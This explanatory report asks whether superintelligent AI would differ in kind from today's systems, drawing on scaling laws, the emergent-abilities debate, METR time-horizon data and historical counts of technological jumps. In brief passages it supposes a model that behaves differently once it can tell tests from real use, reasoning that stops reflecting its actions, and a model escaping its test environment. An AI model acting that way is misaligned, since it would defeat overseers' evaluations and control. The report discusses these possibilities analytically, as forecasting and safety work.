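# Would Superintelligent AI Be Different in Kind from Today's Systems?

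## What superintelligence and a difference in kind mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. As of December 2026, nobody has built one. Researchers disagree about how it would relate to today's AI systems. Some expect present trends to continue and produce a more capable machine of the same kind. Others expect a difference in kind, meaning that people could not predict what the machine would do or follow its reasoning, and much of what they had learned from earlier systems would no longer apply.

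The disagreement matters in practice because almost everything researchers know about how AI behaves comes from experiments on existing models. If superintelligence continues present trends, those experiments are a guide to it. A company whose test for deception has proved reliable on ten generations of models would then have good reason to trust it on the eleventh. If the trends break, that record may mislead the company. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, accepts that extrapolating from today's systems carries this risk, so it also works down from the theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

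In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early case that superintelligence "would not be just another technological development". He argued that it would do research with superhuman efficiency and so bring explosive progress in every scientific and technological field. This claim is about consequences, and it could be true of a machine that was internally only a bigger version of a current one.

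### Definitions of superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

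Good's paper offers some support for both answers to this question. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. That makes the step look like a matter of money. But he expected his theory of the brain to explain only part of how the first ultraintelligent machine would work. He declined to say anything about its successors, which ultraintelligent machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

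A definition of this sort needs breadth. If superintelligence only meant exceeding human ability at something, a pocket calculator would qualify, an objection raised in *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a sceptical web page from AI Myths. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, avoided this problem by requiring an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. He also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they cannot do some things that any person can; the scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation.

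In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave collectives a place after all, as one of three forms that superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It is strongest on work that splits into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation.
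- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster or better at the things they can do. Bostrom's analogy is the gap between other animals and humans.

Two of these forms, speed and numbers, can naturally be described in multiples. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. *Superintelligence 5* notes that it is not obvious what multiplying quality by ten would mean. So if superintelligence does differ in kind, the difference is most likely in quality. However, Bostrom argued that the three forms differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each is good at from the start, but not in their "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. For example, a large enough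 population of fast, human-level minds might design a mind of higher quality.

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of human experts across virtually all domains, which excludes single-domain systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The machine must reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The 2010 limit keeps the standard fixed, since people with later technology could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

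A machine that was much smarter than every individual expert, yet less capable than a whole research field, would meet Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence but not DeepMind's. Most arguments about a difference in kind need only Bostrom's looser definition, so this report uses it from here on. The choice still affects the answer, because a stricter definition describes systems further from today's, which gives current trends more chances to break along the way.

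### Intelligence as a single scale

If superintelligence means more intelligence, it helps to have some quantity for it to be more of. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one. They started from an informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

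Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. The environment, μ, returns an observation and a reward after each action. Chess or an exam can serve as an environment, because the goal is built into the reward. E contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. Υ (capital upsilon) is the resulting score.

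Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest descriptions of 2, 3 and 10 bits. Their weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the third environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in each of the first two and nothing in the third scores 0.1875, nearly two hundred times as much. This is why Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess and nothing else, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

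The score makes intelligence a continuum because it gives every agent a single real number. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. The table-keeping program scores higher, followed by a version that remembers more of its history and then one that also plans a step ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The formula marks no point where ordinary intelligence stops and another kind begins. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, rely on this when they leave the thresholds for AGI and ASI loose.

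A continuous scale of intelligence does not rule out a difference in kind. Temperature is also measured on a continuous scale, and water still boils. Systems could pass through every level of a real-valued score, but they need not, and the next system may score far above the last. Because of the score's weights, an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe can also add at most 2^(−1000) to the total, so a machine could acquire an elaborate, world-changing skill while its score hardly changed.

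The measure also has problems in principle. Nobody can compute K exactly, and the ranking of two agents can depend on the reference computer that defines program length. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would fall on their scale, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom AI Myths quotes, rejects the whole approach because he holds that one can only understand intelligence relative to a specific problem. As a partial answer, Genewein and colleagues restrict the sum to tasks of present and future human interest, which loses many of the mathematical guarantees. They use the score as a frame for thinking and do not try to measure anything with it, which seems the right amount of trust to place in it.

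### What today's systems can and cannot do

As of December 2026, today's systems are large language models and agents built from them. The models are neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further on tasks and feedback. Agents are models that use tools and work over many steps. Genewein and colleagues list some recent achievements of these systems. AI systems have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They have also proposed a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. Other systems have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, or found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted fixes. Yet the same technology still has trouble learning continually from experience, handling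 very long contexts, planning robustly and making decisions in interactive settings. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for this mix of superhuman ability on some tasks and subhuman ability on others. As a result, AI will not pass human level at a single moment, because the first system to match the median human on most tasks will already be far above that level on many.

### Four things that might jump

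People who argue over a difference in kind often mean different things. They may mean a difference in ability (what a system can do), behaviour (what it does with that ability, and towards what goals), human understanding (whether people can follow how it reaches its results), or predictability (whether people can say beforehand what it will be able to do, or what it will do in a given case). A jump in one need not bring a jump in the others. Calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, yet they still behave as intended, and people can still understand and predict them.

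In the opposite case, smooth growth in ability can produce a sharp change elsewhere. Suppose that the proofs an AI system writes start at ten pages and double in length every year. A mathematician who can check 2,000 pages a year falls behind after eight years, when the proofs reach 2,560 pages. The threshold comes from the mathematician's fixed capacity to read proofs. Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, could still certify the result, so the mathematician would know that the theorem was true without knowing why.

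A model's behaviour could also change suddenly while its ability improves gradually. For example, a model that slowly gets better at telling a test from real use might act one way until it can tell them apart, and another way afterwards. How predictable a model is depends on what one wants to predict. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters and the computing power and data used to train it. Genewein and colleagues judge that such laws have forecast improvement well over limited ranges, though some simple ones have broken down. Even a good forecast of average error does not predict which tasks a model will master, let alone what it will do in a particular case.

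### Speed is not abruptness

A discontinuity is a jump in some measured quantity far larger than its past trend would predict. Growth can be fast without being discontinuous. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown quite steadily over the past decade, by about fourfold a year. The table compares a series growing at that rate with an invented one that grows by 10% a year except in one year, when it rises twentyfold.

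| Year | Fast and smooth | Slow with one jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 64 | 24.2 |
| 4 | 256 | 26.6 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 29.3 |

The fast series ends about 35 times higher, but anyone could have predicted the rest of it from its first three figures. That method fails for the slow series in year 3, when it jumps about thirty years ahead of its own trend. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, can likewise be fast or slow and, separately, smooth or abrupt. Even hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, follows a smooth curve up to the point where the formula gives infinity.

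Smooth growth is less reassuring than it sounds. At fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs become 64 times bigger in the three years a regulator might need to write a rule. Computing power is also only an input. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the computing power of the step before, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear progress. If ability rises in proportion to computing power, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues regard both as possible, along with anything in between. Progress can also look smooth on one measure of output, such as the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate), and discontinuous on another.

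### A working test for a difference in kind

There is no agreed test for a difference in kind. The phrase suggests a difference that cannot be described as having more of the same property, but it does not specify which property to compare. Large and small language models differ only in degree if we compare their parameter counts, but someone who needs half a million lines of code translated would consider them different in kind if only the large one could do it.

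From here on, this report therefore counts a later system as different in kind if what people learned about the earlier one no longer holds for it. This has already happened in the history of AI. Legg and Hutter observed in 2007 that if somebody changed the rules of chess, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. AI Myths presents the same brittleness as a general fact about AI systems. That lesson was sound for game-playing programs, but it is a poor guide to a language model, which can read the new rules and carry on, though not always well. By this test the change was a difference in kind, even though it came through many models over several years rather than in one sudden jump.

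The test applies to each lesson separately. For a superintelligence, it might still be true that more computing power lowers prediction error, but no longer true that a model's written reasoning is a fair guide to its actions. Nobody can know the result until the later system exists. Before then, the best anyone can do is ask why a lesson has held so far. If it follows from the way a system learns, it should last as long as people build systems that learn that way. It may not last if it has held only because the systems were too weak to break it, as when a model stays inside its test environment because it cannot find a way out.

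## Whether steady growth in scale brings sudden abilities

The most direct route from today's systems to superintelligence would be to keep training larger models on more data. Whether this would bring a sudden change depends on how abilities respond to scale. Researchers can already study this, because the computing power used to train existing models varies by many orders of magnitude.

### How prediction error falls

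A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in computing power. If C is the computing power that goes into training, loss is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), so every tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a more detailed formula:

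L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which training cannot remove. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes about a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81. The typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 14% to 16%.

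These figures don't show how much more the larger model can do, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens test ordinary grammar and vocabulary. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%, the model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.000005.

A smooth loss curve is compatible with sudden abilities, because it could consist entirely of small jumps. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns separate skills one at a time, each of them abruptly, starting with those that help most often. If the usefulness of the skills falls off as a power law, thousands of these jumps add up to a smooth power law in the loss. The researchers built an artificial set of tasks on which a network learned in this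 way. It is less certain whether large language models do.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of its examples is short arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. The accuracy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model family, stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters.

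Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from how the models were scored. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, they found that more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence came from two metrics. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the sharp rise became gradual. They also made emergent abilities appear in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

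For example, suppose a task has 100 equally hard steps, all of which must be right, and an error on one step does not affect the chance of an error on another. If the accuracy per step is p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^100.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the 100-step task | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
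| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |

The same underlying improvement looks different under each of the three measures. If an examiner gives credit for each correct step, a good model appears to get slightly better. If the examiner counts only finished tasks, the model appears to go from useless to dependable. The last column shows a tenfold gain each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten.

Real agents somewhat resemble this example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step.

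### What the metric explanation leaves out

Scoring with partial credit removes the jump from the graph, but the jump may remain in practice. A program with one wrong line in a hundred may not run at all. All-or-nothing scoring is the right measure for someone who needs a working program, because they will notice little benefit while the accuracy of each line climbs towards 99%, and a great deal soon afterwards.

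Steps are also rarely independent, because an agent can notice a mistake and repair it. At 98% accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds 13% of the time. If the agent learns to catch and fix four out of five of its mistakes, the effective error rate drops from 2% to 0.4% and the success rate rises to 67%. The jump would come from this new skill, since the agent would be no better at getting steps right the first time.

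There is also evidence that some abilities really do begin at a particular point in training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compares models of different sizes by their loss instead of their parameter count. On some tests, the models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. The pattern persisted when the researchers used continuous metrics. However, researchers find the threshold for a task by watching models cross it, so this result gives little warning of new abilities.

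Chance also plays a part, because training starts from random parameter values and two runs with the same design can end with different abilities. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models on tasks such as counting, then tested them on longer sequences than they had seen in training. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. Larger models were more likely to learn the task, and this probability changed smoothly with size.

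Suppose 20% of training runs produce an ability at one model size, 50% at the next and 80% at the largest. A laboratory that trained a hundred models of each size would see the success rate rise steadily. A company that can afford only one run at each size might see two failures followed by a success, and conclude that the ability had emerged at the largest size. Frontier developers are closer to the company's situation, so some of the jumps they observe may be due to chance.

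Attempts to predict new abilities have had mixed results. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a smaller scale than usual. They used the size of this shift to predict emergence in models without the extra training, in the best cases with up to four times the computing power of the largest model they had used. That is about one year's growth in the largest training runs. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes with scale and reported that only 39% of cases followed a smooth, predictable trend.

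The metric explanation therefore accounts for many, but not all, of the sudden abilities in the 2022 examples. Even where it is correct, researchers can use it to forecast an ability only if they have first worked out which steps the task requires and how accurate a future model will be at each.

### How METR measures time horizons

Time horizons offer another way to track progress, because they put easy and hard tasks on one scale. METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

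P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon may not be able to do every two-hour job, because the test tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most office work depends on earlier conversations and has no automatic test of success. METR compares its human testers to new hires, who lack the background of an established employee.

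In *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with 228 tasks, METR calculated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. A forecaster who relied on the long-run trend would have greatly underestimated recent growth, even though no single model had made a sudden jump over its predecessors.

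The absence of such a leap is some evidence about the effect of scale. In August 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked back, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, on arguments that much larger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by then. Greenblatt reported that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps.

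These measurements show growth more reliably than they show any one model's level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to include uncertainty in the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ.

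Few tasks separate the strongest models. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an important range of the older suite had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes lengthened the horizon considerably. A small jump on the chart may therefore reflect only one or two more completed tasks.

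The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A modest improvement could move a model quickly through the range where difficulty is nearly flat, and the chart would show a sudden jump.

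### METR's November 2026 update

By spring 2026 the strongest models had nearly exhausted the task suite, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results on 20 November, using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, so the growth rate is probably more reliable than the one-week figure.

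The results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

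A likely reason for the gap is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, so it needs a way to measure success. A computer can check a proof or run a program within seconds, and can do so millions of times. Nobody can check the choice of a research direction this way, because it may take a year to prove right or wrong. If this explanation is correct, more computing power will keep bringing fast gains on tasks that computers can check quickly, and slower gains on other tasks. METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate how much slower.

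Superintelligence requires breadth, so this unevenness limits what can be inferred about it from a trend. Exponential progress on checkable tasks could continue for years without producing superintelligence. But a way to train judgment as effectively as coding could make the slow domains catch up quickly, and a chart of software tasks would not show this in advance.

### The companies' own horizons

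Figures from inside the AI companies are far lower than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on work their staff had given to agents. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

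The success rates in OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), allow a rough check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) lists them for two ranges of task length. Success means that the agent finished without human help. The values in the lower half of the table come from drawing METR's curve through each pair of rates, with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

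| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October agrees with the 16 minutes. The calculation also supports Naam's claim that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the forecasts implied. But the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months. That rate, a doubling about every five months, is not very far from METR's pace. Readers could find rapid growth or near-stagnation in the same four percentages, depending on the reliability they require.

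The 16-minute estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because it lies far below the shortest tasks in the table and depends heavily on the slope between the two success rates. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 24, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. The Rundown AI adds that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the improvement may reflect better choices about what to delegate.

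The 80% horizons on the other side of Naam's ratios are also estimates. METR did not measure them. Naam derived them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 16 minutes, a ratio of 33 implies nearly nine hours on METR's scale. Naam also gives larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which compare the companies' horizons with an estimated 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, so his OpenAI figure depends on the comparison.

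Part of the gap arises because the two sides measure task length differently. METR's testers start without context and probably take longer than an experienced employee would. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take a new hire most of a day, and METR would record the longer time. Some internal tasks may also be impossible for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing file or an unclear request. Naam discusses this objection himself. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

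Even so, much of the gap is probably real. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, work on issues from actual software projects. Its code passed the maintainers' automated tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, none was fit to merge without changes. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents inside OpenAI succeed on 79% of the checks that researchers make on training runs but fail on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

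The length of task an agent can complete also depends on how much human help it gets. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, and Fortune (2026) reported at the time that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The same generation of agents can therefore complete days of work with supervision, but unaided they can manage only about two hours at a 50% success rate and perhaps 15 minutes at 80%.

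Naam is therefore right that METR's horizons overstate how much ordinary research a company can leave to agents. His figures are weaker evidence against rapid progress, since the internal success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months.

### Which ability comes next

Even a reliable average is a poor guide to how a model will do on a single task. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and found that among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came only from independent slips, as in the 100-step example, a model with a two-hour horizon would have about an even chance on every two-hour task. As horizons grow, tasks move from always failed to always solved, and some may do so between one model and the next. A task's length gives little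 indication of when it will move.

Forecasts of the average have done better, though not well enough to rely on for planning. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In March, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The horizon of a working week in METR's November update, which is based on a different set of tasks, is at the top of her January range and well short of her March guess.

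Cotra also described how smooth growth might lead to an abrupt change. Splitting the debugging of one failing test among several people doesn't help, but teams routinely split a year-long software project into pieces that take days or weeks. If every long project can be split this way, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some planning the work and others carrying it out. Horizons would rise steadily to that length and then stop being a limit. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a project cleanly is itself a long task and people work better when they understand the whole. She thinks it may still work for a surprisingly large class of software.

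Growth in scale is therefore reason to expect smooth improvement on average and abrupt changes on particular tasks, including some very important ones. People can predict roughly how much better the next model will be at checkable work, but rarely which task it will be the first to master. Under the working test for a difference in kind, lessons about today's systems of the form "the model cannot do this" are the least likely to last. A safety measure that relies on such a lesson could fail from one model to the next even if every aggregate measure stayed on trend.

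## How suddenly past technologies improved

Large language models have existed for less than a decade, so their history is a short record for judging how often progress jumps. Other technologies have much longer records. If bridges, ships and explosives nearly always improved in small steps, AI probably will too, unless something sets it apart. This is an argument from base rates, which means estimating how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened, then adjusting only for evidence about the specific case.

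The argument goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Google DeepMind now relies on a similar argument in its safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning no large jumps in general ability relative to the computing power, research effort and data that go into AI. Its first piece of evidence is that large jumps are rare in technology generally. Under this assumption, DeepMind's safety methods don't have to work on arbitrarily capable systems.

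### How AI Impacts counted jumps

The main evidence on how rare jumps are comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which AI Impacts, a small research group, updated until 2020. The group collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, partly by offering rewards of $50 to $500, according to Discover. It then looked for historical data on natural measures of each technology, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and ended up with 38 trends.

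AI Impacts measured each jump in years of past progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a quantity rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend.

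It found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
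- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends, and put the average rate of such jumps at about 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, a single measure would have roughly a 1% chance of a jump in a decade, while twenty independent measures would have about an 18% chance of at least one. A jump in at least one of many measures is therefore much less surprising than a jump in a measure chosen beforehand.

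### Two of the jumps

Before 1919, the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a converted bomber at an average of 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts put the jump at 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace pointed out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, could already fly about as fast as a record-breaking liner. It could not fly the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the ocean, though. Aircraft got faster over the next sixteen years, but the crossing record didn't reflect this until they had the range to cross, so it rose all at once.

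The first intercontinental missile followed a similar pattern. Grace thinks someone who tracked rocket speeds could have predicted that jump. Scoring AI tasks without partial credit can hide gradual progress in the same way.

Nuclear weapons were a far larger jump. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as strong as TNT per kilogram to about twice as strong, which is two doublings. The first nuclear bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That is another eleven doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact figures and gets about 7,000 years.

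Early nuclear weapons, however, did not clearly make explosive energy cheaper. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same explosive energy from an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including development costs spread over the bombs built by 1946. But *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing, even with development costs included.

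People often compare AI with nuclear weapons. Grace (2015) explained in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that they usually have in mind the threshold at which a nuclear pile goes from nearly inert to highly reactive as engineers add material. The jump in explosive strength was a separate change that came mainly from the difference between nuclear and chemical energy, so it is not evidence that AI research will behave like a chain reaction.

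### How far the count applies to AI

AI Impacts looked for trends that contained jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Some errors could make the figures too low, since it studied some trends only over short periods. The ten events are not fully independent, because four of them come from three related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

The size of a jump depends on which curve the researcher extends. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which made it some 400 years early on an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing more like a hyperbola, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Progress in AI could also follow a hyperbola if AI speeds up its own development, so two forecasters could disagree about whether the same AI system was a jump.

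Jumps were most common in features that are useful but not a technology's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 product trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. One plausible reason is that when many people are trying to improve something, they find the easy gains early. Many people are trying to improve general AI ability, so this pattern suggests that progress there is more likely to be smooth.

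A harder problem is that AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, so a ten-year jump is much larger in a fast-moving field than in a slow one. METR's time horizon has grown about 3.6-fold a year since 2019, so a ten-year jump would multiply it by about 365,000. A model that could do two-hour tasks would be replaced by one that could do tasks requiring 365 years of full-time human work. AI Impacts would not count a one-year jump, from two hours to about seven, but the new model could easily defeat a safety measure designed for the earlier one. The rarity of ten-year jumps in slower technologies is therefore weak evidence against jumps of a year or two in AI.

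Changes in the rate of growth are also common. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The growth rate of METR's time horizons has also changed sharply, but so far without a jump.

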